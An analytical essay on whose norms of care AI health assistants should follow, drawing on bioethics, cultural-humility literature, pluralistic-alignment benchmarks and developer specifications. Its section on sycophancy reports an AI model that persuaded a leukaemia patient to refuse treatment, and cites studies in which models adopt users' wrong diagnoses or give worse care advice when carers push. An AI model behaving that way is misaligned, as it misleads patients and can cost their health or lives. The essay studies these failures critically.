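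Even without such conflicts, a community is rarely uniform. *Identity and Healing in Three Navajo Religious Traditions* describes three prominent healing traditions on one reservation, and Navajo-speaking grandparents who can't converse with their English-speaking grandchildren. In *Navajo Indian Medicine*, Coulehan (1980) found that most seriously ill Navajos used both medicine men and hospitals. People also pick up norms from their profession and their country, so a Navajo nurse has at least two sets of norms. An assistant that applied the 1995 findings to a Navajo user would be guessing that person's views from those of 34 other people.

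### Relativism and divided loyalties

Macklin objects that relativism leaves nobody able to justify criticising a practice. This is a serious problem for anyone who holds that custom is always right. Fan, however, believes in an objective good, so he can say that a family that neglects a sick mother is acting wrongly, whatever its neighbours think. Metz can say the same on the basis of what people owe one another. But both answers rely on a standard above local custom, and an assistant's designers would need to know that standard before they could tell the assistant when to stop deferring to custom.

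Migrants raise a different difficulty because they live among several sets of norms at once. The mother in Case B may be a migrant, since her hospital writes in English and she reads another language. *Refugee Family Health Brokers' (FHBs') Experiences with Health Care Providers* reports on people who help refugee relatives deal with American doctors. One of them said that patients "have a right to know what is going on with them", and then said that with cancer, the doctor should talk to the family first and let them decide whether to tell the patient. Neither view should be dismissed as borrowed from another culture, because the speaker holds both.

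The anthropologists Sargent and Smith-Morris, in *Questioning Our Principles*, agree that individualistic autonomy is a Euro-American value, but they don't want doctors to infer a patient's values from a list of cultures. They propose adapting Kleinman's explanatory model approach to how people make medical decisions. Peters and colleagues likewise suggest that a chatbot could learn about its user through conversation instead of mirroring a culture. The daughter in Case C names no country or religion, so the assistant has to begin by asking her. In Case B, however, the assistant would be asking the son, and his mother might describe the family's norms differently.

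## The wishes of the person who asks

Individuals, not communities, write to chatbots, and an individual may keep the norms of his or her upbringing, reject them, or keep only some. On the individualist view, an assistant should therefore take its norms of care from the person it is talking to.

The psychologist Charles Ridley describes a patient who is, among other things, a Mexican American, a father, a Catholic, a mechanic, a night-school student and a resident of East Los Angeles. Tervalon and Murray-García (1998) use this example in *Cultural Humility Versus Cultural Competence* to argue that only the patient can explain how these roles fit together and how they relate to his illness.

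An assistant that defers to the user can still follow the community's norms when the user wants it to. A pregnant woman in Huancayo who trusts her mother-in-law can tell the assistant so, and it can give advice that suits the household's customs. The user also usually bears the consequences of the advice. The man in Lagos is the one with the fever, so he has a strong claim to decide which risks to take.

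### Kleinman's questions

An assistant has to find out a user's wishes before it can follow them, and Kleinman's interview questions are one way to do this. Kleinman and Benson (2006), in *Anthropology in the Clinic*, list seven. Three cover parts of the patient's explanatory model: the cause of the illness, its likely course and what it does inside the body. The other four cover what the patient calls the problem, how it affects body and mind, and what the patient most fears about the condition and about the treatment. Earlier versions also include a question about what treatment the patient thinks he or she should receive.

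The wording matters. The doctor asks "What do you call this problem?", and Kleinman and Benson contrast this with asking what Mexicans call it.

Suppose that in Case A the assistant gives the man his recipe and tells him that a two-day fever in Lagos calls for a malaria test. It then asks what he thinks caused the fever and what worries him most about getting treatment. He answers that he spent the weekend mending a roof in the sun, and that his last trip to a hospital cost him two days' wages. The assistant can now respond to his reasons without having to guess what Nigerians believe about fever. It can explain that he needs the test because malaria and exhaustion may feel alike at first, and suggest that he ask whether a nearby pharmacy does one.

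The warning comes before the questions in this exchange because the man may never reply. A doctor can ask all seven questions before giving any advice, since the patient is in the room.

*The Labor of Storytelling* (Goel, Mott and Ford, 2026) presents a prototype chatbot whose opening interview covers seven topics adapted from Kleinman's model. The chatbot then lists what it has gathered, and the user chooses which statements it may keep. The researchers used it to prompt discussion with 21 chronically ill people in the United States, so the study can't show whether such an interview improves care.

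Some AI researchers have tried the opposite. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical models lose accuracy when patients describe an illness in their own words. One prompt in the study tells a model to extract the clinical facts and delete the rest, including mentions of herbal tea, home remedies, care the patient couldn't afford, and a mother who insisted on the visit. This might suit an exam question, but in Case A it would delete what the man is asking about.

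### Cultural competence and cultural humility

Cultural competence became prominent in American medicine in the 1980s. According to *The CARE (Curiosity, Attentiveness, Respect and Responsiveness, and Embodiment) Model*, its early teachers often assumed that doctors struggled with patients from other backgrounds because they lacked information about them. Their remedy was to teach doctors about other cultural groups.

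Tervalon and Murray-García describe a Latina woman who lay moaning some hours after surgery. A Latino doctor remarked that she seemed to be in a great deal of pain, but her nurse dismissed this, saying she had taken a course in cross-cultural medicine and knew that Hispanic patients over-express their pain. Tervalon and Murray-García instead propose cultural humility, a lifelong habit of examining one's own assumptions and power over patients. A humble doctor learns from the patient how much culture has to do with the illness, which may be very little.

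Kleinman and Benson similarly criticize what they call the "trait list approach", which treats a culture as a set of known facts, such as that Chinese people eat pork and Jews don't. Millions of Chinese people don't eat pork, and one of the two authors is a Jew who eats it. In one of their cases, a Mexican man in California kept missing his HIV-positive son's appointments. The clinicians blamed a different cultural understanding of the disease, but an anthropologist talked to him and found that he understood HIV and its treatment almost completely. He drove a bus, often late at night, for very low pay, and had no time to get to the clinic.

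An assistant could make the nurse's mistake on a larger scale, because its training includes far more generalisations about Hispanic patients than one nursing course could. But it needs knowledge as well as humility. Coining, a Southeast Asian healing practice, leaves lines on the skin, and Tervalon and Murray-García warn that a doctor who has never heard of it may mistake the marks on a Cambodian child for abuse. An assistant can use what it knows to understand a user's answer, or to think of a better question, without predicting the answer.

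There is little evidence that any of this improves health. Kleinman and Benson say that no robust research shows cultural competence improving clinical services, and they blame researchers for not measuring it. Their own method has a similar gap. *An anthropological approach to teach and evaluate cultural competence in medical students* (Hsieh, Hsu and Wang, 2016) describes a project in Taiwan that trained students to write short ethnographies of their patients. The researchers analysed the 91 accounts the students handed in but didn't measure how the patients fared. The project does show that doctors outside the West have a use for the method.

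A person-centred policy may not change how people think. For *The meanings of cultural competence in mental health* (2016), Aggarwal, Cedeño and colleagues held focus groups at a hospital whose policies recommended attending to the individual. Patients, clinicians and administrators there still defined cultural competence partly by group traits.

### Relational autonomy and the right to delegate

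Defenders of relational autonomy argue that people make their own decisions through their relationships, so a woman who talks to her sisters before an operation is exercising her autonomy in the ordinary way. On this view, an assistant can defer to individual users without treating them as if they decided alone.

*Scaffolding informed consent* (Wilkinson and Levy, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of relational theory of autonomy. On procedural accounts, a person can hold any value autonomously as long as she would endorse it on reflection. Substantive accounts also require her to hold certain values. If a woman tells an assistant that her husband makes decisions about her health, a proceduralist asks whether she endorses this arrangement on reflection. On some substantive accounts, the arrangement may not be autonomous however firmly she endorses it.

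Wilkinson and Levy add that people rely on others even to work out what their own values mean. In their main example, a doctor advises a woman with breast cancer. The doctor asks whom she has talked to about big decisions in the past, and then what kind of help she wants. She may want only the facts or a recommendation, or she may want the doctor to choose. The doctor may encourage her to consult people she trusts, but mustn't insist.

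Patients who let the doctor choose are delegating, as the woman with the brain tumour did when she let a relative handle the communication. An assistant can respect delegation to a husband or a doctor fairly easily. Delegation to the assistant itself is harder to respect. A user who writes "just tell me what to do" wants the assistant to choose, and to do so it needs a norm of care from a source other than the user's wishes.

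In Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, the language model helps the patient decide and leaves the decision with her. The proposal is for informed consent in hospitals and has four phases:

1. A doctor discusses the patient's goals and values and introduces the system.
2. The patient talks to the model at home, for as long as she likes, about the treatment and what matters to her.
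3. The model writes a report on her questions and concerns, and on anything she seems to have misunderstood.
4. The doctor reads the report, talks through the gaps with her and confirms her consent.

The model could also help her explain the options to her family and prepare for that conversation. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson think patients everywhere could benefit from this help, because Western patients also tend to decide with relatives, friends and advisers. They take this claim about Western patients from Levy, who holds that Westerners are individualists in theory but not in practice.

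That is plausible, but much of the evidence that Wilkinson and Levy present doesn't address whose decision is final when, for example, a family disagrees about chemotherapy. In one series of experiments, people thought they understood zips and flush toilets until someone asked them to explain how these work. This suggests that people depend on what others know.

Allen and colleagues hold that a competent patient should keep the final authority and control what the system shares with relatives. This suits a family that helps the patient decide, but not the kind of family Fan describes, which shares that authority with her.

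They also suggest that the system could start from regional and demographic patterns, then adjust to what the patient says and does. They want safeguards against stereotyping, but this starting point is close to a trait list, and a patient could correct it only if she noticed the model's assumption about her. The plan is untested as a whole. It also relies on a doctor at the start and the end, but none of the three cases involves one.

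### The burden of being questioned

A man with a fever who wants a recipe may not want to spend effort answering questions first. Kleinman and Benson warn that patients can find attention to their culture intrusive and feel singled out by it. Allen and colleagues worry that a consent system would give patients one more decision to make, and that many would click through it as they do terms and conditions.

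Some people welcome a chatbot's questions. In the diary study *More than Decision Support* (2026), 18 of 25 patients said that chatbots had helped them describe their symptoms clearly and professionally. But people who agree to keep a diary for researchers probably have more patience than most, and these participants were preparing to see a doctor, so the questions had an obvious purpose.

Kleinman and Benson reduce their approach for busy clinicians to asking what matters most to the patient. An assistant could ask the user the same thing, and ask a second question only if the answer would change its advice.

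### Wishes shaped by constraint

People's stated wishes may reflect what they have learned to do without. Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences. The man in Lagos might say he doesn't want a malaria test when in fact he gave up on tests after the last bill. An assistant can ask whether he would take the test if it were free. If he would, the assistant should help him look for a cheap one.

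Upbringing is harder to deal with than price. Wilkinson and Levy note that a woman brought up to put others first may find it harder to be autonomous. But asking what she would want if she had grown up differently is little use, because there is no such woman to ask. They also think a decision can still be the patient's own even if she would have decided otherwise without her family. Other people influence nearly every decision, and whether it is her own depends on the kind of influence. They suggest that doctors ask patients whether they feel pressure from relatives to choose something that would be wrong for them.

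Some relational theorists object that family-centred medicine entrenches roles that limit autonomy. Their opponents reply that this objection undervalues preferences just because circumstances shaped them. The reply has some force, since circumstances shaped Western preferences too. Wilkinson and Levy think some patients ask for the bare facts and decide alone because they mistakenly believe that autonomy requires it.

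If an assistant overrode every wish that looked adaptive (shaped by a lack of options), it would most often overrule poor people and women in strict families, who already have the least say. It is safer to tell the user about an option she may not know she has and leave the choice to her.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with users when they should not. One cause is that the systems that score a model's answers during training tend to reward agreement. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) begins with Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025 an AI model convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. His son consulted two doctors who had written a study the AI cited, and both contradicted the AI. Riley still refused treatment, and by the time he relented it was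 too late to save him.

He had the right to refuse treatment, but he based his refusal on a false belief that the AI had reinforced. An assistant that defers to a user on what to do about an illness still has no reason to change its account of what the illness is.

Manoranjan and colleagues tested whether models distinguish the two. They gave nine models 1,391 written cases and had a simulated patient insist on a wrong diagnosis for three more turns without adding new symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. When the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one, the rate was 32.1% on average, but only 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the free models behind two popular assistants at the time. Claude never accepted an invented disease, while Gemma-3-27B, an older open model, did so half the time.

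When a patient expressed doubt without naming another illness, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations. A model may therefore abandon its own diagnosis even if it rarely adopts one the user suggests. The tests were in English, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, and real patients may push less hard or less often.

The results complicate the case for having assistants use Kleinman's questions, which invite users to state their theories. Most of the changes came only after the patient pushed back, which suggests that asking is less risky than giving way afterwards. A gentle manner may add to the risk. Manoranjan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in Nature by Ibrahim and colleagues, which found that models trained to be warmer validated wrong beliefs more often. They also cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that models complied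 with illogical requests about drugs.

### When the user is not the patient

In Cases B and C the user is writing about a parent. Users often ask about someone else. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's assistant from January 2026. One in seven of the conversations about personal symptoms or conditions concerned somebody else, such as a child. *Prevalence and predictors of artificial intelligence chatbots use for caregiving* surveyed 1,300 American carers and found that 37% used chatbots, and that a quarter of those who did used them for caregiving.

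The claim that the user bears the consequences is false in these conversations. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested what models do when a carer wants worse care than the guidelines support. They wrote 450 cases about older parents, children and animals, and had a simulated carer talk to each model for up to five turns. The table shows the share of cases in which a model gave inappropriate advice after first answering a neutral question appropriately, counting only cases where that first answer was appropriate.

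| Model | Carer states no preference | Carer wants the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Another AI model judged the advice, and it probably exaggerated the effect. Two medical trainees rated a small sample of the conversations about people. A carer's preference raised the failure rate by 20.0 percentage points in one trainee's ratings and 16.7 in the other's, compared with 46.7 in the AI judge's.

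Some of these failures would look different if the user were the patient, because an adult who understands the evidence and still wants a drug that probably won't help is making a choice about his own body. But in one conversation, the patient was a baby who was spitting up and had no say in the treatment. Claude Sonnet 5 offered the parent unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for the baby, even as it repeated its objections.

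On the individualist view, then, an assistant should yield more readily to patients than to carers. Mishra and colleagues tested whether models do this, using 112 of the cases about older people in which either the parent or an adult child could be writing. A preference for the worse option raised the failure rate by 35.4 percentage points when it came from the patient and by 33.4 when it came from the child, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When a carer pressed for the worse option, few answers included a question about the patient's wishes or a suggestion to check them. These appeared in 12.6% of the answers where the models' advice first went wrong and 17.5% of the final answers where it stayed sound.

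An assistant that behaved this way in Case B would probably give the son his altered translation without asking what his mother would want. But if the point of deference is to let people decide about their own bodies, her wishes are the ones that count.

Telling a model to put the patient first helps somewhat. When Mishra and colleagues added an instruction in the children's cases to prioritize appropriate care for the patient while acknowledging what the carer wanted, failures fell from 56.7% to 42.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40.1% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That instruction is itself a norm of care, supplied by the researchers rather than the user.

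## A range of views within shared limits

Universal principles, community norms and the user's wishes each leave some cases undecided. Pluralists therefore want an assistant to serve people with many different norms, within limits that all of them could accept, instead of giving priority to a single set of norms.

The case for pluralism is partly technical. Companies train assistants on human ratings of their answers, so the assistants learn to write what raters prefer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) that this method fits the assistant to an average preference and treats disagreement as noise. If half the raters want a prognosis put bluntly and half want it softened, the assistant may learn a style that neither half wants.

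Sorensen and colleagues also argue that many modern societies value accepting competing views for its own sake. That argument will not persuade everyone, because a man who believes there is one right way to treat a dying parent loses something when an assistant presents his duty as one option among several.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic, and most later research uses their terms.

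**Overton pluralism** means that a model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. If the daughter in Case C consulted such a model, it would present the arguments for keeping her father at home and for moving him to a care home, along with arrangements in between, such as day care.

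**Steerable pluralism** means the model answers faithfully from an outlook someone specifies, such as that of a culture or school of thought, or one based on a single value. For example, if a Catholic couple asked which fertility treatments their Church permits, the model would answer from Church teaching.

**Distributional pluralism** means the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. A health ministry planning a survey on organ donation could ask the model each draft question 1,000 times to see how opinion is likely to divide.

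*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies both cultural alignment and personalization as steerable pluralism. The same model could therefore follow either the community's norms or the user's wishes, and supporters of the two approaches disagree about who gets to steer it.

A small invented example shows how the three modes come apart. Take again the bone drug that would spare five of 100 older women a fracture over ten years. A woman with thin bones asks whether she should take it. Suppose that a survey of 100 people in her town produced these answers:

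| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Take the drug | 50 |
| Exercise and eat better instead | 27 |
| Refuse it, because it turns bone to chalk | 15 |
| Repeat the bone scan in two years, then decide | 8 |

The belief about chalk is false, so the designers filter it out. That leaves three answers, which 85 people gave.

An Overton-pluralistic assistant tells her about all three. If she has asked for advice from the point of view of someone who avoids tablets unless the benefit is large, a steerable assistant suggests exercise and diet. A distributional assistant recommends the drug 59% of the time (50 out of 85), exercise and diet 32% of the time, and a second scan 9% of the time. This works well for imitating a survey but poorly for treating patients, because if 100 women with identical bones asked, about 59 would be told to take the drug, and chance alone would decide which ones.

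Without the filter, the distributional assistant would tell about 15 of the 100 women that the drug turns bone to chalk. Popularity can't replace the filter, because a rule that an answer needs 10% support would keep the claim about chalk and exclude the answer about a second scan, which a doctor might well endorse.

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it, though designers may add restrictions, for instance for safety. Because either condition is enough, a popular mistake counts as reasonable unless someone excludes it or the evidence against it is conclusive. They recognise that a badly chosen range of answers produces false balance, and suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. But support differs from certainty, since the woman would learn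 little about whether the drug would help her from knowing that half her neighbours would take it.

### Who sets the limits

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that designers need principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse as fair. On his view, designers don't have to discover the true morality.

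One of his proposals borrows the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same principle, each for their own reasons. For example, the principle might be that an assistant must warn a man with a fever in Lagos about malaria. A Muslim may accept it because life is a trust from God, a Confucian because a son owes it to his parents to look after the body they gave him, and a liberal because nobody can choose freely without knowing the danger. Because they don't have to accept each other's reasons, this requires less agreement than Beauchamp's common morality does.

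But views overlap least in the hardest cases. Fan and an American cancer specialist could agree about the malaria warning and still disagree about whether the mother in Case B must hear her diagnosis. If the assistant enforces only the norms everyone accepts, it has no rule to apply to her son's request, and adding one would mean taking a side.

Gabriel also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, which asks people to choose principles without knowing who they will be. Behind the veil, a person choosing a rule for Case B might turn out to be the son, a mother who wants the truth, or a mother who dreads it. She would probably want somebody to ask the mother how much she wants to know, because that serves both kinds of mother. However, a mother who is asked may guess the truth. Fan could also object that the veil makes each person choose as a separate individual, which is the approach he disputes.

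In a later paper, *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that the right principles for an AI system are those produced by a fair process, and that the system's conduct must be justifiable to everyone it affects. The mother is affected even though she never types a word, so an assistant that followed her son's instructions perfectly could still treat her claim unfairly. But people have to take part in a fair process, and Okin's warning about elders who speak for young women applies to any panel a company might convene.

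Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues at Oxford instead propose dividing authority among three tiers in *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023). National or international rules restrict every system, the provider adds its own restrictions, and users tailor the system within those limits. In Case A, the law might forbid advertising false cures for malaria and the company might require a warning about fever, while the man would choose the language, the level of detail and whether to have the tea.

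This arrangement answers the worry that personalization has no limit. However, a community gets its own tier only if it has a government, as the Navajo Nation does, or runs its own health service. The women in Huancayo could adjust their own assistants, but as a group they would have no say in the limits.

### Tests on health questions

Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether models are pluralistic about health. Their dataset, *VITAL*, contains 13.1K situations and 5.4K multiple-choice questions from existing surveys, polls and collections of moral dilemmas (their detailed breakdown gives 13,601 and 5,245). They used a language model to pick out the health-related items. People who checked a tenth of the set judged 80% of those items to be about health. One of the larger clusters concerns sacrificing one life to save several, a standard philosophical dilemma that few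 people ask a chatbot about when they are ill.

Each mode has its own score. For Overton pluralism, each situation has a list of relevant values, such as health, autonomy and the duty to protect others for "Abstain from vaccination". A separate language model checks each answer sentence by sentence, and the score is the percentage of listed values that the answer covers. For steerable pluralism, the score is how often answers keep to the requested outlook. For distributional pluralism, it is the distance between the distribution of the model's answers and the distribution of answers in a real population.

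Shetty and colleagues tested eight models, including ChatGPT and open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They compared several methods, including asking a plain question, adding an instruction to be pluralistic, and using ModPlural. In ModPlural, one model summarises comments from smaller models, each trained to represent a particular community or perspective. ModPlural did worse than adding the instruction on all eight models.

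Some of the same researchers then tried to improve on ModPlural with EthosAgents, described in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025). EthosAgents creates six new characters for each situation, each with a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a role. One is a "Public Health Steward" who believes in collective wellbeing and utilitarianism. A language model writes a comment in each character's voice. Depending on the mode, the main model then summarises the comments, selects the most relevant one or combines the characters' answers statistically.

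The table gives the Overton scores for the seven models that appear in both papers, as percentages of values covered.

| Model | Plain question | Told to be pluralistic | ModPlural | EthosAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 |
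| Qwen 2.5 14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 |

EthosAgents beats ModPlural on every model and does very well with the two Qwen models. But Zhong and colleagues left the simple instruction out of their comparison, and it scores higher than EthosAgents on four of the seven models. On average across all seven, the instruction covers 31.4% of the values and EthosAgents covers 29.9%. For Gemma and ChatGPT, even the plain question does better than the six characters.

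Zhong and colleagues report accuracies between 58.25% and 66.51% for six of the models on the steerable tests. The items have 2.29 options on average, so random guessing would be right 44% to 50% of the time. EthosAgents also matched the real spread of opinion more closely than the three methods they compared it with.

All these models are old now, so their scores are weak evidence of what current assistants can do. The scoring method also has problems that testing newer models wouldn't fix. Shetty and colleagues found that longer answers tend to score higher, since each extra sentence is another chance to mention a value. But a short answer may be better for a sick person. All the questions are in English, which is a serious gap in a test of cultural diversity.

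Scoring answers by value coverage can also reward the wrong thing. One situation in the set is "donating a kidney when i have only one". Shetty and colleagues print extracts from two answers, and the one with better coverage mentions unequal access to healthcare and religious taboos. This person most needs to hear that losing an only kidney means dialysis or a transplant, and that surgeons should refuse to remove it. A value coverage score gives an answer no special credit for including those facts.

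EthosAgents has a further weakness as a test of pluralism, because an AI model invents all six characters. They reflect one system's portrayal of how people differ, and few patients would describe themselves as utilitarians. Zhong and colleagues asked human judges to compare 100 pairs of answers, and the judges mostly preferred EthosAgents. However, two of the paper's authors were among the judges, and the judges agreed with one another only modestly.

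Scoring an assistant's answers may not show which values produced them. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how closely models follow an organisation's own way of deciding, and found that in one domain, models that differed greatly in this were about equally accurate. An assistant could likewise give the daughter in Case C an acceptable answer for reasons her family would reject, and then answer her next question badly.

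One result does support Sorensen and colleagues' complaint about averaging. Shetty and colleagues measured entropy, which is zero when a model always picks the same answer and rises as it spreads its choices more evenly. On the questions about population opinion, entropy fell from 1.54 in the version of Gemma without alignment training to 0.33 in the version with it, and from 0.98 to 0.32 for ChatGPT. Alignment training seems to make models' answers more uniform. That is an improvement for advice about a drug dose, but it means that millions of people may hear the same opinion on a contested question of care.

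### What developers tell their models

In practice, companies set most of the limits, and two of them have published long accounts of how they want their models to behave. One is OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Every rule in OpenAI's Model Spec has a level of authority. Nobody in a conversation can override a rule at the top level, called "root". Rules at the bottom level, called "guidelines", stop applying when the context implies the user wants something else. OpenAI puts as many rules as it can at the bottom level to avoid paternalism, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the document's old and new versions.

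This ranking limits how far a model may adapt to a culture. A "red-line principle" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which covers ChatGPT and the company's other consumer products, says that localization should never override any rule above a guideline, except to comply with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the red-line principles unchanged. So a cultural cue can change the tone of an answer or any other low-level default, but it can't override a higher rule. A community's customs can require an exception only if they are also law.

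OpenAI also promises in its red lines not to let anyone use its models for "undermining human autonomy". Beauchamp and Fan could both accept this commitment but would still disagree about whose autonomy it protects in Case B.

The new text is clearer on steering. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users may ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model should not infer one merely from what it thinks they want to hear. The daughter in Case C could ask for a Confucian view of her duties and get one, but calling herself the eldest would not count as asking for it.

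According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model also has to keep what a user said separate from what it has inferred, and users should never have to wonder whether they would have had a better answer without personalization. A universalist could accept the second requirement, which means that the man in Lagos should never have to wonder whether the assistant would have told him more about malaria if he had asked from Oslo.

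Case B is harder. Under the value of care, the model should consider people who rely on its work as well as the user, and should follow the social and professional norms of the situation. The mother relies on the translation, and a professional translator would be expected to translate all of it. But the family's social norms may favour leaving the word out, so the same value can support either choice. Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach the model how to handle difficult cases. In one of them, a user who once asked the model to stop impulsive orders of sweets now wants a chocolate pudding. The approved response is to ask whether this is a deliberate exception, but in Case B the assistant can't ask the mother the equivalent question.

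Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Only tests can therefore show users whether the models behave as OpenAI intends.

OpenAI asked over 1,000 people worldwide for their views on these rules, turned those views into proposed guidelines and compared the guidelines with the Model Spec. Many of the preferences matched the existing text. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and set some aside "based on principle or feasibility".

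This is a small step towards the fair process that Gabriel and Keeling want, though it is more than most companies have done. A sample of 1,000 people drawn in proportion to the world's population would include fewer than 30 Nigerians, too few to show how opinions on family consent differ between Lagos and a northern village. OpenAI also decided which disagreements counted as matters of principle.

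Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic sets out a short list of absolute prohibitions, but mostly explains its reasons and asks the model to use judgement. It asks Claude to behave in ways that people from many traditions and worldviews would have reason to welcome, to help people on their own terms, and to avoid flattening the world's diversity. This is close to Gabriel's idea of principles that people can accept for different reasons.

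A critic in Fan's tradition could still call these values, chosen by a company in San Francisco, Western and individualist. Under the constitution, Claude should respect each user's right to make decisions about their own life, which assumes that those decisions belong to the individual. Its standard of honesty rules out even white lies, although many families regard staying silent or lying out of mercy as part of caring for the sick.

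Part of the reply is that the constitution leaves people free to live by other values. A woman who wants her brothers to decide about her operation can say so, and Claude should help her on those terms. The emphasis on character isn't uniquely Western either, since Confucian ethics is largely about virtue. But that freedom doesn't help the mother or her son in Case B, because she is not the user and his request affects her.

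The better reply is that a son who tells his mother a merciful lie risks only her trust in him, while an assistant answers millions of people. If it is willing to deceive some of them for their own good, all of them have a reason to doubt it, whether they are Confucians or liberals. Anthropic gives a similar argument for its strict standard. The argument doesn't depend on individualism, and it supports a rule against deception by the assistant, not a rule about what family members must say to one another. It is less decisive when the son asks for a translation and gives it to his mother himself, because then he is the one deceiving her, with the assistant's help.

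### When a person needs advice

Pluralism suits Case C best. The daughter's dilemma is about duties and feelings more than facts, she has time to think, and a fair account of several views might help her talk to her brothers. In Case A, the shared limits determine most of the answer. Any defensible limits would rule out drinking the tea and ignoring the fever, so a pluralist assistant would give the man the same warning as a universalist one and leave the rest to him.

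Describing a range of views does not settle Case B, because the translated report must either include the word "cancer" or leave it out. The assistant could tell the son about several views on nondisclosure, and perhaps change his mind. If he still wants the word removed, whether the assistant complies will depend on the limits its designers set, and people disagree about what those limits should be.

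Some people also want the assistant to choose for them. If a woman who has just learned that she has breast cancer asks her assistant to tell her what to do, and it replies with four perspectives and the values behind each, it has respected the different traditions but not her request. Sorensen and colleagues favour Overton pluralism for advice because it encourages people to deliberate. This helps people who are able to deliberate, but it burdens someone who is frightened or in pain.

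An assistant can often avoid this by tying each recommendation to a reason for choosing it. It could tell the woman with thin bones that she should probably take the drug if she fears a broken hip more than ten years of tablets, and that exercise and another scan are sensible if she doesn't. This gives her real advice in two sentences and leaves the weighing to her. According to 日本時事新聞, the new Model Spec similarly says that when several approaches are reasonable, the model should briefly show the important trade-offs if there is reason to think the user would want to compare them. It also warns against turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

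If she says she doesn't know which she fears more, the assistant can recommend what it thinks most people in her position would want, but then it needs a view of who those people are. Even in a short list, one option has to come first, and a tired reader may take it as the advice.

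## What assistants do by default and how they react to cultural cues

An assistant usually has to answer before it knows anything about the user's values, so a great many people receive its default answer, the one it gives when the user has shown no sign of culture or preference. Tests of models from 2025 and 2026 give little evidence that this default is neutral or that assistants can tell from a few hints whose norms apply. If both were true, designers could avoid much of the argument about norms by having the assistant start from the neutral default and adjust once the user revealed something about herself.

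### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each dilemma ends with "What should I do?" For example, a newly married woman's husband and both families want her to give up her job. Two are about health. In one, a doctor has advised someone with severe anxiety to see a therapist, but the family says therapy would bring shame on them. In the other, a patient doubts a prescribed treatment, but the family says questioning doctors is inappropriate.

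For nine countries, the models received each dilemma in three forms: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. For the United States, they received it only in English, with no country named. Two other AI models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, rated each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting the family or group first) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced.

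Jeripity Venkata then compared the ratings with the World Values Survey, which interviews people in dozens of countries about their beliefs. Each dilemma has a matching survey question, and each country's average answer is converted to the same 1-to-5 scale. The misalignment score is the rating of the advice minus the survey value. For India, the advice averaged 3.04 and the survey values 2.22. The score of +0.82 means the advice was more individualist than Indian opinion.

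The average over all 840 answers was +0.76. GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89) scored almost the same, and Gemini scored lower (+0.46). The table gives the averages by country, calculated from the audit's appendices. Because of rounding, some gaps differ from the published ones by 0.01 or 0.02.

| Country | Advice | Survey value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
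| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
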